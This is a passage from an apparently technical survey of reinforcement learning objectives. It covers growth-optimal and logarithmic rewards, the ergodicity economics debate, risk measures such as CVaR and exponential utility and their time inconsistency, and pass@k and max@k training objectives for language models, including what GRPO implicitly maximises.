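The logarithm works here because the player wins or loses a percentage of their wealth. In most applications of reinforcement learning, nobody knows in advance how the size of the rewards depends on what the agent has already collected. For such cases, Baumann and colleagues estimate a transformation from data. Their method looks at how much the return R varies from one step to the next. If v(u) is the variance of the next change when the return so far is u, the transformation is

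h(R) = the integral, up to R, of 1/√v(u)

This makes the changes in h about equally variable whether the return is large or small. When the player stakes everything on the coin toss, the next change is +0.5u or −0.4u, with a standard deviation of 0.45u. The integral of 1/(0.45u) is proportional to ln u, so the formula recovers the logarithm. In practice, the algorithm fits a smooth curve to the squared changes in one recorded trajectory. PPO learned a winning policy with this transformation (last row of the table). With a risk-averse exponential transformation, which is common in risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, the agents always learned to bet nothing.

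Baumann and colleagues also added their transformation to REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that updates the policy after each full episode, and tested it on two standard tasks with five runs each. In cart-pole, a cart has to keep a pole upright. They trained on 100-step episodes and tested on 200-step episodes with a pole twice as long, and the version with the transformation did slightly better than the ordinary one. In reacher, a simulated arm has to follow a target. When they made one of its links 50% longer, the ordinary version ended close to the lowest possible reward, while the version with the transformation still worked.

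These two tasks provide much weaker evidence against expected return than the coin toss does. They test whether a policy still works after the environment changes, and a policy can fail that test even if it was optimal in the training environment. In cart-pole, each step before the pole falls earns the same reward, so the rewards don't compound and a transformation has no compounding to correct.

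Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, avoid having to learn a transformation first. They combine the usual objective with an estimate of the long-run growth rate:

(1 − λ) · expected discounted return + λ · growth rate

where λ is between 0 and 1. For rewards that compound, the geometric mean of the growth factors estimates the growth rate. Rewards in other tasks can be negative, so Sheng and Baumann use a modified version. They add up the rewards over a window of N steps, take the N-th root of the size of the sum, and restore its sign. With N = 2, a sum of 9 becomes 3 and a sum of −100 becomes −10.

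On Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, every tested value of λ above zero did better than ordinary multi-step Q-learning, and on cart-pole most values did. Both the median and the mean reward improved. If the policies were also better by the conventional score, at least part of the benefit came from easier learning, as with several of the average-reward algorithms. Lunar Lander also used a window of only two steps, and the square root of two steps' reward has little to do with growth over a long trajectory. The growth rate has a clearer meaning in the coin toss, where the method also learned a winning policy.

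In *Model-Agnostic Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-Ergodic Contexts*, Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis (2026) leave the reward unchanged and vary the length of each training episode. In one of their games, a safe action multiplies wealth by 1.2, while a risky one halves it with probability p and doubles it otherwise. An agent that maximises expected wealth should switch to the safe action when p exceeds 0.53, while one that maximises long-run growth should switch at 0.37. Agents trained on single-decision episodes switched near 0.53, and the switching point moved towards 0.37 when each episode repeated the decision.

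In their other game, the agent bets a fraction of its wealth on an investment that triples the stake or reduces it to a fifth. The agent chooses the fraction once, the game applies it for up to 20 rounds, and the reward is the total profit. With more rounds per episode, the agents' bets came close to the Kelly fractions.

Repeating the bet does not change which policy has the highest expected profit, although Verbruggen and colleagues present it as a way to teach the agent about the effects of time. If both outcomes are equally likely, betting everything multiplies expected wealth by 1.6 per round, or about 12,000 over 20 rounds. Nearly two thirds of that comes from trajectories with at least 19 wins, which happen about once in 50,000 episodes. An agent that trains for 100,000 episodes would see about two of them even if it always bet everything. As Verbruggen and colleagues say, typical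 outcomes dominate what the agent experiences. The agent learns a sensible bet because it estimates its stated objective badly, and an algorithm with more data or a better estimate could go back to betting everything. For an owner who wants long-run growth, putting the logarithm in the reward seems safer.

### A delivery robot with too short a horizon

Baumann and colleagues open their 2026 tutorial with a different example. A delivery robot earns 100 points for each delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The direct route goes through a crowd and takes 10 steps, so a successful trip earns 90 points, but the robot has a 1% chance of being destroyed by somebody in the crowd on each trip. The safe route takes 20 steps and earns 80. The direct route has the higher expected reward per trip, 89.1 against 80. But a robot that always takes the direct route is certain to be destroyed eventually,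 while one that takes the safe route can keep earning forever.

Baumann and colleagues use this to illustrate how an average can mislead. The average in question covers only one trip, though. If a robot earns nothing on the trip that destroys it, its expected total over n trips on the direct route is

90 · (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99ⁿ) = 8,910 · (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

compared with 80n on the safe route. After 22 trips the direct route is still slightly ahead, with 1,767 against 1,760. After 23 trips the safe route leads by 1,840 to 1,839, and its lead keeps growing. Anyone who maximises the expected total over 23 or more trips already chooses the safe route.

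The robot can make two direct trips in the time one safe trip takes, so when its time is fixed, the safe route has the higher expected total only from about 1,900 steps onward. With no deadline, the direct route has an expected total of at most 8,910, and its average reward per step is zero, against 4 for the safe route. A discounted agent chooses the safe route only if γ is above about 0.9992, so at the common setting of 0.99 the robot would go through the crowd.

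The horizon in this example is too short, and a longer one fixes the problem. In the coin toss, a longer horizon makes things worse, because the expected advantage of betting everything grows with every round. So only the coin toss raises the question of whether to maximise expected reward at all.

### Is long-run growth a new criterion?

Maximising the expected logarithm of wealth is a case of maximising expected utility. In *The Peters Paradox*, the economist Roger Farmer points out that a person with logarithmic utility would refuse Peters's sequence of bets. The coin toss is therefore an argument against maximising expected money, which economists don't recommend as a general rule. *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (Doctor, Wakker and Wang, 2020) adds that expected utility theory ranks probability distributions and requires no assumption about averages over time. The theory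 also applies to a choice that somebody makes only once.

Peters accepts the mathematical part of this, and noted in an earlier paper, *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, that the formula for long-run growth is equivalent to the logarithmic utility that Daniel Bernoulli proposed in the eighteenth century. The disagreement is about where the utility function comes from. In the usual theory, it describes a person's preferences. Peters and Adamou (2018) argue in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* that it follows from how wealth changes, and that the right function is the one that turns changes in wealth into an ergodic growth rate. This is the logarithm if wealth grows by percentages, and wealth itself if it grows by fixed amounts. In *Expected Growth Criterion*, Lawson (2022) works out which axioms a person's preferences must satisfy for this account to describe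 them.

If utility describes preferences, different players can reasonably bet different fractions in the coin toss. A player whose utility is the square root of wealth should bet half every round, and one whose utility is −1/wealth should bet about an eighth. After enough rounds, a player who bets a quarter will almost certainly be richer than either of them. But the square-root player has no reason to switch, because after 1,000 rounds betting half gives an expected square root of wealth about 4.7 times as high as betting a quarter does, and this advantage keeps growing.

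The economist Paul Samuelson made this objection to the Kelly criterion for decades. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, agrees that the Kelly criterion maximises expected utility only for the logarithm. Samuelson also objected that no number of bets guarantees a good result. Ziemba illustrates this with a simulation of 700 bets, each of which pays back 1.14 on average for every 1 staked. The Kelly bettor started each of 1,000 runs with a wealth of 1,000. The median final wealth was 17,269, and 166 runs ended above 100,000, but 13% of runs made no profit and the worst ended with 18. A player who bet half the Kelly amount had a lower median, 8,043, but made no profit in fewer than 5% of runs.

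Ziemba replies that these objections are correct but that the criterion is still useful for people who make many bets and want their wealth to grow. A result from the economist Harry Markowitz supports this. With probability 1, the Kelly investor will eventually be ahead of an investor with a lower growth rate and stay ahead forever. Markowitz did not conclude that everyone should invest this way, since an investor with a finite life may need the money before that happens.

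Samuelson and Robert Merton objected on more technical grounds that the limit of expected utility over an infinite horizon is not an expected utility. Ziemba answers with work by David Luenberger, which defines preferences directly over infinite sequences of wealth. For investors who care only about the very long run, this leads either to the expected logarithm of wealth or to a trade-off between the logarithm's mean and variance.

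Maximising expected growth rate can also lead to a choice that hardly anyone would make. Doctor and colleagues describe two processes that start with $10,000 and run for three rounds. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 each round and leaves less than a cent. Process B multiplies wealth by 10 each round, except that with probability 1 in 10,000 it multiplies it by 10 to the power −200,000. B ends with $10 million more than 99.9% of the time. Yet its expected growth rate is much lower, because the average base-10 logarithm of its factor is about −19, compared with −3 for A. The difference would matter over hundreds of thousands of rounds, when the disaster would happen repeatedly, but almost everyone prefers B over three rounds. The example counts equally against logarithmic utility, which would also require choosing A.

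Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares growth maximisation with expected utility on a standard investment problem, where a risky asset has expected return μ and volatility σ and a safe one has return r. Maximising growth means investing the fraction (μ − r)/σ² in the risky asset. Maximising expected utility means investing (μ − r)/(aσ²), where a is the investor's constant relative risk aversion. The results are equal when a = 1, which is logarithmic utility, but expected utility also covers investors who are more or less cautious. Toda then asks how much a person should spend when young, in middle age and in retirement. Growth maximisation has no obvious answer, since any spending reduces the growth of wealth. Toda calls ergodicity economics pseudoscience on the grounds that it lacks testable predictions beyond simple cases like the investment problem.

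Experiments on how people bet make that charge harder to sustain. If the theory of Peters and Adamou describes people, the same person should take different risks when the rules for gaining wealth change. Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, found that their subjects' choices fitted a roughly logarithmic utility when wealth changed by percentages and a roughly linear one when it changed by fixed amounts. Doctor and colleagues had criticised an early version of this experiment because the subjects' payment depended on only ten randomly chosen rounds out of 312 and had upper and lower limits, and because percentage changes are harder to judge, which may itself have made people more cautious. Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, ran another such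 experiment with preregistered analyses and concluded that the theory predicts people's choices. But even if people adapt in this way, it doesn't follow that they or an artificial agent should.

Baumann and colleagues argue in their 2023 paper that a machine has no psychology and therefore no attitude to risk, so its objective should come from the dynamics of the environment. But the machine works for somebody, who may want something other than the fastest growth. Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, argue more generally that no theory of decisions under uncertainty can do without psychology. They describe ergodicity economics as "traditional growth optimisation with a new metaphysical justification". Eleven of its supporters replied that this conclusion depended on two mistakes. Ford and Kay (2024), in *Rejoinder on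 Ergodicity Economics*, say that these supporters misread their paper and left their criticism unanswered.

The best bet also depends on how many games the owner is playing. Doctor and colleagues quote Peters accepting that the ensemble average is meaningful when many players share their winnings. Suppose ten players each toss their own coin, bet everything, and split the total equally after every round. Their money is typically multiplied by about 1.04 per round, compared with 0.949 for a player alone. With more players the factor approaches 1.05, so a company that runs thousands of such agents from one account can let each maximise its expected profit. But if all the agents bet on the same coin, the company is in the same position as a single player.

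## A two-stage gamble judged by its worst outcomes

A player who maximises the logarithm of wealth is cautious but still maximises an expected value. Banks and engineers often express caution differently, by looking only at the worst part of the distribution of returns.

Suppose an agent's return is 0 with probability 1/2. Otherwise, the agent chooses between a certain return of 4 and a gamble that returns 3 or 20 with equal probability. It can judge the two options before it starts or when it reaches the choice.

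| | Sure 4 | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return, from the start | 2 | **5.75** |
| Expected return, at the choice | 4 | **11.5** |
| Mean of the worst 75%, from the start | **1.33** | 1.00 |
| Mean of the worst 75%, at the choice | 4 | **8.67** |

At the start, returns of 0 make up 50 of the worst 75 percentage points. If the agent plans to take the sure 4, half of the 4s make up the other 25, and the mean is 0.25 × 4/0.75 = 1.33. If it plans to gamble, the 3s make up the other 25, and the mean is 1.00. Once the agent reaches the choice, a return of 0 is no longer possible. The worst 75% of the gamble now consists of all the 3s and half of the 20s, so its mean is (0.5 × 3 + 0.25 × 20)/0.75 = 8.67, which is higher than the sure 4. An agent that follows this rule therefore has time-inconsistent preferences, because it plans to take the sure 4 but gambles when it reaches the choice.

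### Three ways to score risk

The rule in the table is conditional value at risk (CVaR) with α = 0.75. CVaR at level α is the mean return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. It equals the expected return at α = 1 and approaches the worst possible return as α goes to 0. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, use an equivalent formula for a return R:

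CVaR(R) = the maximum over y of [ y − (1/α) · E[shortfall of R below y] ]

The shortfall is y − R if R is below the target y, and zero otherwise. The best target for the plan that takes the sure 4 is y = 4. The expected shortfall is then 0.5 × 4 = 2, and the formula gives 4 − 2/0.75 = 1.33 again.

The mean–variance criterion subtracts a penalty for spread:

E[R] − c · Var[R]

Penalising variance can reverse the preference in the same way. With c = 0.08, the sure 4 scores 1.7 from the start and the gamble 0.2, but at the choice the gamble leads by 5.7 to 4. The penalty also applies to unusually high rewards, so raising the top prize from 20 to 40 would lower the gamble's score at the choice from 5.7 to −5.9.

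Exponential utility uses a parameter β, which is negative for a cautious agent. (A positive β makes the agent seek risk, which some researchers use in training language models.) Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expectation*, write it as

J(R) = (1/β) · log E[exp(βR)]

For small β, exp(βR) is about 1 + βR + β²R²/2, so its expected value is about 1 + βE[R] + β²E[R²]/2. Since log(1 + z) is about z − z²/2, the logarithm is about βE[R] + (β²/2)(E[R²] − E[R]²). Dividing by β gives

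J(R) ≈ E[R] + (β/2) · Var[R]

With β = −0.01, the plan to gamble has an exact score of 5.41, and the approximation gives 5.40. With β = −0.1, the exact score is 3.30, but the approximation gives 2.29 because it leaves out skewness and all higher-order terms.

### Why expected values are consistent

The expected return from the start is ½ · 0 + ½ · (the expected return at the choice). The first term is the same for both plans, so the option with the higher expected return at the choice also has the higher expected return from the start. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, note that most risk measures lack this property.

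Exponential utility without discounting is consistent for the same reason, since it ranks plans by the expected value of exp(βR). With β = −0.1 the agent prefers the gamble at both times, and with β = −1 it prefers the sure 4 at both times. Rewards already received don't change the ranking, because they multiply exp(βR) by the same constant for every option. Other utilities of the total return, such as its square root, are also consistent if the state records the return so far.

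Under CVaR, the outcomes in one branch affect how the agent judges the other. When the agent evaluates the gamble from the start, the tail includes only the worst half of the outcomes that follow the choice, because zeros from the other branch fill the rest of the tail. When it evaluates the gamble again on reaching the choice, the tail includes the worst three quarters of those outcomes. This dependence on the other branch violates the independence axiom from the section on reward functions.

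The reversal can also make an agent more timid. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) describes an agent with α = 0.1 that has a 90% chance of getting 2 and a 10% chance of reaching a second decision. There it can take 0 for certain, or a gamble that gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. At the start, the outcomes of the second decision make up the worst 10%, so the agent compares the two options by their means, 0 and 0.7, and plans to gamble. Once it reaches the decision, the worst 10% of the gamble is −2, so it takes the 0.

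### Keeping to the plan

An agent can keep to its original plan by adjusting α as it goes. In the main example, it would judge the choice at α = 0.5 instead of 0.75. The worst half of the gamble's outcomes average 3, so it would still choose the sure 4.

Gagne and Dayan simulate such an agent in a grid. It starts in the top left corner, gains 3 for leaving on the right, loses 2 for leaving on the left, and loses 15 for falling off the bottom. Moving right is twice as likely to knock it down a row as moving left. With α = 0.18 at the start, the committed agent keeps heading right even from the bottom row, although an agent that began there with the same α would go left. An agent that applies α = 0.18 afresh in every state heads right at first but turns back once it has slipped down. The committed agent's choice in a state therefore depends on how it got there.

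Another way to commit is to fix the target y from the CVaR formula. For a fixed y, maximising the score means minimising the expected shortfall, which is an ordinary expected-reward problem. Luo and Delage describe the standard method, which adds the return so far to the state and gives no reward until the end, when the reward is minus the shortfall. With a target of 4, the sure 4 has no shortfall and the gamble has an expected shortfall of 0.5, so when the agent reaches the choice, it keeps to its plan and takes the sure 4. An agent that recalculated its best target at that point would raise it from 4 to 20. The expected shortfall would then be 16 for the sure 4 and 8.5 for the gamble, so the agent would gamble.

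Changing the reward can produce the policy with the best CVaR, but the designer has to search for the right target, which depends on the policy they are trying to find. A target also works for variance, which is the smallest possible expected squared distance from a fixed number. Chen and Dang (2026), in *Convergence of Neural Network Policies for Risk–Reward Optimization*, use both forms to train policies from the starting point, and note that for criteria like these the result is the best plan for an agent that commits to it.

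The method has practical drawbacks. The return so far can take any value, so tracking it gives even a small MDP infinitely many states, and the only reward comes at the end. A common alternative samples whole trajectories and learns only from the worst fraction α of them. With α = 0.1, it discards 90 out of 100 trajectories, including every success. It can also have nothing to learn from, because if α were 0.5 in the main example, the worst half of the returns would all be 0 whatever the agent did. Luo and Delage add a second objective, based on quantiles, that uses all the trajectories, and they report much faster learning.

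### A popular shortcut that fails

The return so far is awkward to track, so in 2015 Yinlam Chow and colleagues proposed adding the current risk level α to the state instead. This level always lies between 0 and 1, so a program can divide its range into a fine grid. Many later algorithms used the method, but Hau and colleagues proved that it can return the wrong policy however fine the grid is.

The method relies on the fact that CVaR equals the lowest expected return an imaginary opponent can cause by reweighting the outcomes, without multiplying any probability by more than 1/α. The agent must choose its policy first, and the opponent then chooses the worst weights for that policy. Chow's method reverses the order, so the agent can adapt its actions to the opponent's weights, which can make the value too high.

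The main example shows the error if the first branch pays 4.5 instead of 0. With α = 0.75, taking the sure 4 has a CVaR of 4.17 and gambling has a CVaR of 4.00. The worst weights for the sure 4 put as much probability as possible on reaching the choice, while the worst weights for the gamble put as little as possible on it, so no single set of weights is worst for both plans. The method uses weights in between and reports 4.32, which no policy achieves. At the risk level of 0.53 that it assigns to the choice, both options score exactly 4, so it may return the gamble.

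The method still gives the right value for a fixed policy, and Hau and colleagues' result does not affect methods that track the return so far. Gagne and Dayan based their calculation of the committed policy in the grid on Chow's method, so their policy may not be the best. In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) also found that in some MDPs, no single policy that tracks its risk level is optimal for every starting α. They recommend training a separate policy for each level of caution that users need.

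### Applying the measure afresh at each step

A recursive risk measure avoids reversals by working backwards. At the choice, the gamble has a CVaR of 8.67, so the agent will take it over the sure 4. One step earlier, the agent faces 0 or 8.67 with equal probability, which has a CVaR of 0.25 × 8.67/0.75 = 2.89. Planning to take the sure 4 would give 1.33. The agent therefore prefers the gamble at both times, but it is no longer maximising the average of the worst 75% of final returns, which is 1.00 with the gamble and 1.33 with the sure 4.

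A recursive measure can also make an agent extremely cautious, because the extra weight on bad outcomes compounds. With α = 0.1, each step can multiply that weight by ten. In a variant of Gagne and Dayan's two-decision example, the recursive agent accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid a loss of 5 that has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, even after an unlucky first step.

Compounding also makes the value hard to estimate. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, point out that error bounds for recursive CVaR grow with (1/α) to the power of the number of remaining steps. With α = 0.1 and five steps, that is a factor of 100,000. They study agents that can't observe their exact state, such as a robot unsure whether it is near a cliff. Their planner applies CVaR to the cost of the current step, over the states the robot might be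 in, and then minimises the expected sum of these costs. Because the caution is built into the per-step cost, any standard planner works and the factor 1/α doesn't compound. However, the method deals only with uncertainty about the current state. If the robot always knows its state, the method becomes ordinary expected-cost planning, however risky the future is.

### Exponential utility with a discount

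Discounting makes exponential utility inconsistent as well. The direct criterion applies the formula for J to the whole discounted return. At step t, the future return counts γᵗ times as much, which has the same effect as replacing β by βγᵗ. The plan therefore becomes less cautious over time and eventually maximises the ordinary expected return. To keep β fixed, Evan Porteus proposed a recursion in 1975:

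V(s) = the maximum over actions a of [ r(s, a) + (1/β) · log E[exp(βγV(next state))] ]

Thoppe, Naskar and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*, prove that the direct and recursive criteria can select different policies. In their example, an agent with β = −1 repeats a two-step round without end:

- Action a pays nothing at once, then 4 or 0 with equal probability.
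- Action b pays 0.5 at once, then 4 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise.

Action a averages a total of 2 per round, and action b averages 1.5. With γ close to 1, the exponential score of a single round is 0.67 for a and 0.78 for b. Under the recursive criterion, b is the better choice for every γ below 1. The direct criterion ranks "always a" above "always b" once γ is close enough to 1, because most rounds come late, when the criterion is less risk-averse and the higher average counts for more. If the policy can change over time, the best plan under the direct criterion starts with b and switches to a, after about 30 steps for γ = 0.99. An agent that recalculated its plan every round with β = −1 would never switch.

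The gap is sometimes small. Thoppe and colleagues also show that if rewards are never negative and every policy is sure to finish the task, the best values under the two criteria differ by at most a constant times 1 − γ when γ is close to 1.

The switch also affects Blackwell optimality. In Thoppe's example, no stationary policy is optimal under the direct criterion once γ is close enough to 1, because the best plan always switches eventually. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (Pitera and Stettner, 2026) describes what remains of the property in finite MDPs whose states mix well. As γ approaches 1, the rule for any fixed step becomes optimal for the long-run average version of exponential utility. If γ is fixed instead, the rule at later and later steps becomes the one that maximises expected discounted return. In Thoppe's example, the first limit gives b and the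 second gives a. A designer who raises γ to approximate a cautious long-run policy should therefore use the early part of the plan.

### Means and tails in experiments

*Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* reports a comparison in which caution had a significant drawback. The agents repeatedly decided whether to keep or replace something, and the results are averages over 30 runs.

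| Trained to minimise | Mean of the worst costs (CVaR) | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR | **15.22** | 8.13 |
| Mean cost | 15.50 | **6.01** |
| CVaR + 0.3 × mean cost | 15.47 | **6.01** |

In *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the CVaR agent reduced the worst costs by 2% but raised the mean cost by 35%. Few owners would want that trade, and giving the mean a small weight reversed it. CVaR measures only the tail, so an agent that optimises it will accept any loss outside the tail for the slightest gain inside it.

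The trade-off was milder on an eight-stage assignment problem in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026), where a recursive risk measure lowered the mean reward from 2.45 to 2.43 and the spread from 0.61 to 0.58. The cautious policy here also maximises expected reward under a more pessimistic distribution of job values, so one could get the same policy by changing the model instead of the criterion.

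Some cautious agents do better on both the mean and the tail mean. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports an inventory task in which one network predicted the distribution of returns and two policies used its predictions. The policy that chose actions by the worst 5% of predicted returns had a mean of 36.4 and a tail mean of −55.3. The policy that chose by the predicted mean had 34.9 and −57.5. The difference in means is less than two standard errors. The second policy also reached only 86% of the best possible mean, so caution may have helped by compensating for errors in the network.

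Jonnalagadda and colleagues found a larger contrast in share trading, but it has the same problem. On prices from 2021 to 2023, their agent with β = −0.01 gained 22%, while the version with β = 0 lost 90%. A policy with the highest expected return could not do worse on average than a cautious one, so the loss reflects poor learning, a changed market or bad luck over a single period, and isn't evidence against expected return as a goal.

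### Is the reversal an argument against risk aversion?

Someone could exploit an agent that reapplies CVaR with α = 0.75 at each stage. Suppose it starts with the right to the gamble. Before the start, it would pay 0.3 to exchange the gamble for the sure 4, because 1.33 − 0.3 is more than 1.00. At the choice, it would pay 4 to swap back to the gamble, because 8.67 − 4 is more than 4. It would end up with −0.3, −1.3 or 15.7, instead of the 0, 3 or 20 it would have had by refusing both trades.

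An agent can avoid this loss by foreseeing that it will want the gamble later and refusing the first trade. Its CVaR is 1.33 if it can commit to a plan in advance and 1.00 if it cannot. The exploitation is therefore an argument against naive planning rather than caution in general, because an agent that maximises the expected value of a concave utility of its total return is cautious and never reverses its preferences.

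A harder question for CVaR is whether the committed agent has a good reason to take the sure 4. By the time it chooses, it has already avoided the zero, yet it turns down a gamble with an even chance of 20 and a risk of losing 1 because the zero could have happened. This is hard to defend if the agent acts only once.

The reason for taking the sure 4 is better if an owner runs 100 such agents and cares about the 75 that do worst. About 50 of them get 0, and having the others take the sure 4 raises the average of the worst 75 from about 1.00 to 1.33. The owner then has a real distribution of outcomes to protect and a natural moment from which to judge it. That moment matters because counting from just after the first coin toss, instead of just before it, changes the best plan under CVaR from the sure 4 to the gamble. A task that never ends has no natural moment from which to start counting.

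## A language model trained on many problems with several attempts at each

CVaR scores a policy by its worst outcomes. Someone who can try a task several times and keep the best result cares about the policy's best outcomes instead. A programmer can generate ten versions of a function and keep one that passes the tests, and a proof checker can discard every failed proof. Developers train language models on problems like these with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, as in the work on shorter reasoning.

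Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Max@k extends this to graded rewards, such as the share of tests that a program passes. It is the expected highest return among k attempts.

### The best of several attempts

Suppose an agent can choose between a certain reward of 5 and a gamble that gives 10 with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise. The table shows the expected best result.

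| Plan | One attempt | Best of two | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 5 every time | **5** | 5 | 5 |
| Gamble every time | 3 | 5.1 | 7.6 |
| Toss a fair coin before each attempt | 4 | 5.8 | 7.3 |
| Sure 5 once, gamble on the rest | **5** | **6.5** | **8.3** |

The gamble has a lower mean than the sure 5, but with two attempts it already scores slightly higher, because a failed attempt doesn't lower the score if the other one succeeds. The coin toss, which mixes the two policies, scores higher than either of them with two attempts. Max@k therefore fails the independence check from the section on reward functions, and no reward for a single attempt can reproduce its ranking.

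A reward for the whole series of attempts can express max@k, the expected best result of k attempts. If the agent's reward after each attempt is the amount by which that attempt raised the best result so far, these rewards add up to the best result. Max@k is then an ordinary expected return over one long episode, but the agent needs information about what happened in earlier attempts.

### What an agent should remember between attempts

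*Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026) works out how much of the past the agent needs. The agent has a fixed number of attempts, each starting from the same state, and can adapt later attempts to earlier ones.

A variant of their first example uses the choice above, except that the safe option fails one time in ten. With two attempts, the best plan that ignores earlier results takes each option once and has an expected score of 6.15. An agent that remembers earlier results can start with the safe option. If that pays 5, the agent gambles, because it can no longer end up with less than 5. If the safe option fails, the agent tries it again, since a 90% chance of 5 is worth more on average than a 30% chance of 10. This policy has an expected score of 6.3. The gap is much larger in some environments. Poiani and colleagues prove that, with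 many attempts, remembering can improve the score by a factor of about 1.24, even over policies that plan a different behaviour for each attempt in advance.

Besides its state and the number of steps and attempts it has left, the agent needs only two things from its history: its best earlier return and the reward it has collected in the current attempt. It needs both. Suppose each attempt begins with a random bonus of 0 or 10, and the agent then chooses between the sure 5 and the gamble. On the last attempt, the expected best results are as follows.

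| Best earlier return | Bonus this time | Sure 5 | Gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | **6.5** |
| 5 | 10 | **15** | 13 |
| 15 | 10 | 15 | **16.5** |

The right choices differ between the top two rows, but an agent that remembers only its best earlier return can't tell those rows apart. They also differ between the bottom two, which an agent that tracks only the current attempt can't tell apart.

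Max@k is also harder to optimise than expected return. Finding an exactly optimal action is NP-hard even when the agent knows the environment and has only two attempts, although rounding the rewards to a grid gives a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time. If the agent has to learn the environment from samples, it needs about k times as many for the same accuracy. Small differences between actions matter more with many attempts, so the agent has to detect them. With 100 attempts, choosing an action that succeeds 1.2% of the time over one that succeeds 1% of the time raises the probability of solving the task from 0.63 to 0.70.

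Most training methods for language models sample each attempt independently, without showing the model its earlier attempts. Poiani and colleagues point out that this is suboptimal, and they see their result as support for systems that revise earlier solutions.

### Training that seeks high rewards

Reinforcement learning often raises a language model's pass@1 while its pass@k for large k stalls or falls below its level before this training. The usual explanation is that training concentrates probability on solutions the model already finds easily.

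In *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to counter this with exponential utility and a positive, risk-seeking β. As β grows, the objective moves from the mean reward towards the maximum. They first tested it on a choice between 100 actions with fixed rewards. The best action paid 1.0, but the policy started concentrated around another that paid 0.6. The policy stayed at 0.6 when β was below 4 and found the best action when β was 4 or more.

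Always taking the action with reward 1.0 is optimal for every β, so this experiment is about how training finds the best policy, not how to define it. Ordinary training can lower the probability of the best action because it also raises the probability of any other action whose reward is above the current average. Jiang and colleagues prove that a large enough β prevents this, and that raising β beyond a certain point slows learning.

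They then trained five language models on mathematics problems, tested them on six benchmarks, and compared the results with those of GRPO, the algorithm also used in the experiments on shorter reasoning. The table gives average pass@1 and pass@32 for three of the models.

| Model | Base | GRPO | Risk-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 6.7% / 30.5% | **21.4%** / 37.5% | 21.3% / **42.0%** |
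| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 4.9% / 28.7% | 26.6% / 45.3% | **28.6%** / **48.3%** |
| Qwen3 4B | 14.8% / 38.4% | 27.7% / 48.1% | **30.3%** / **53.1%** |

Pass@32 improved without a real loss in pass@1. For two other models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the risk-seeking version did better than GRPO but did not beat the base model at high k. An existing method that targets pass@k directly reached a higher pass@32 on the 7B mathematics model (51.0%) but a lower pass@1 (26.2%).

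Jiang and colleagues also looked at individual problems for the 7B model and found that the new objective brought some success on hard problems but made the model slightly less reliable on easy ones. Of the problems that GRPO never solved, 8% became solvable some of the time, while 3% moved the other way. Of the problems that GRPO always solved, 3% became slightly unreliable, while 1% moved the other way.

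When answers are either right or wrong, pass@k and exponential utility both rise with p, the probability of answering a problem correctly. For a single problem, every k and every β therefore gives the same ranking of policies. The rankings can differ only when the training set contains several problems and one policy does better than another on some and worse on others.

### What common algorithms maximise

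*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that several popular algorithms maximise the average of h(p) over all problems, where p is the model's probability of answering a problem correctly and h is an increasing function. Each algorithm picks a problem, samples several answers, checks them, and adjusts the model to make some answers more likely and others less. The algorithms differ in how much weight they give each answer, which determines h.

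The derivation for rejection sampling, which learns only from correct answers, takes a few lines. Write π(y) for the probability that the model gives answer y, and ∇ for the gradient, which records how a quantity changes with each of the model's parameters. Since ∇π(y) = π(y) · ∇log π(y), and p is the sum of π(y) over all correct answers,

∇p = the sum over correct answers y of π(y) · ∇log π(y)

Dividing by p gives

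∇log p = ∇p/p = the sum over correct answers y of [π(y)/p] · ∇log π(y)

The fraction π(y)/p is the probability of answer y given that the answer is correct. So an algorithm that averages ∇log π(y) over only the correct answers performs gradient ascent on log p. REINFORCE, the oldest algorithm of this family, divides the same sum by the total number of answers. Its average step is ∇p, so it performs gradient ascent on p, the expected reward.

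Rejection sampling matches log p exactly if it keeps drawing answers until it has enough correct ones. With a fixed number of answers, it sometimes finds no correct ones and skips the problem, so h is only close to log p.

GRPO subtracts the problem's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Subtracting the average reduces noise without changing the direction of the average step. If the reward is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), and dividing by it makes the average step ∇p/√(p(1 − p)), which is the gradient of 2 · arcsin √p. This result holds for a large number of answers per problem and leaves out GRPO's other components, including the KL penalty. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) independently derives the same function.

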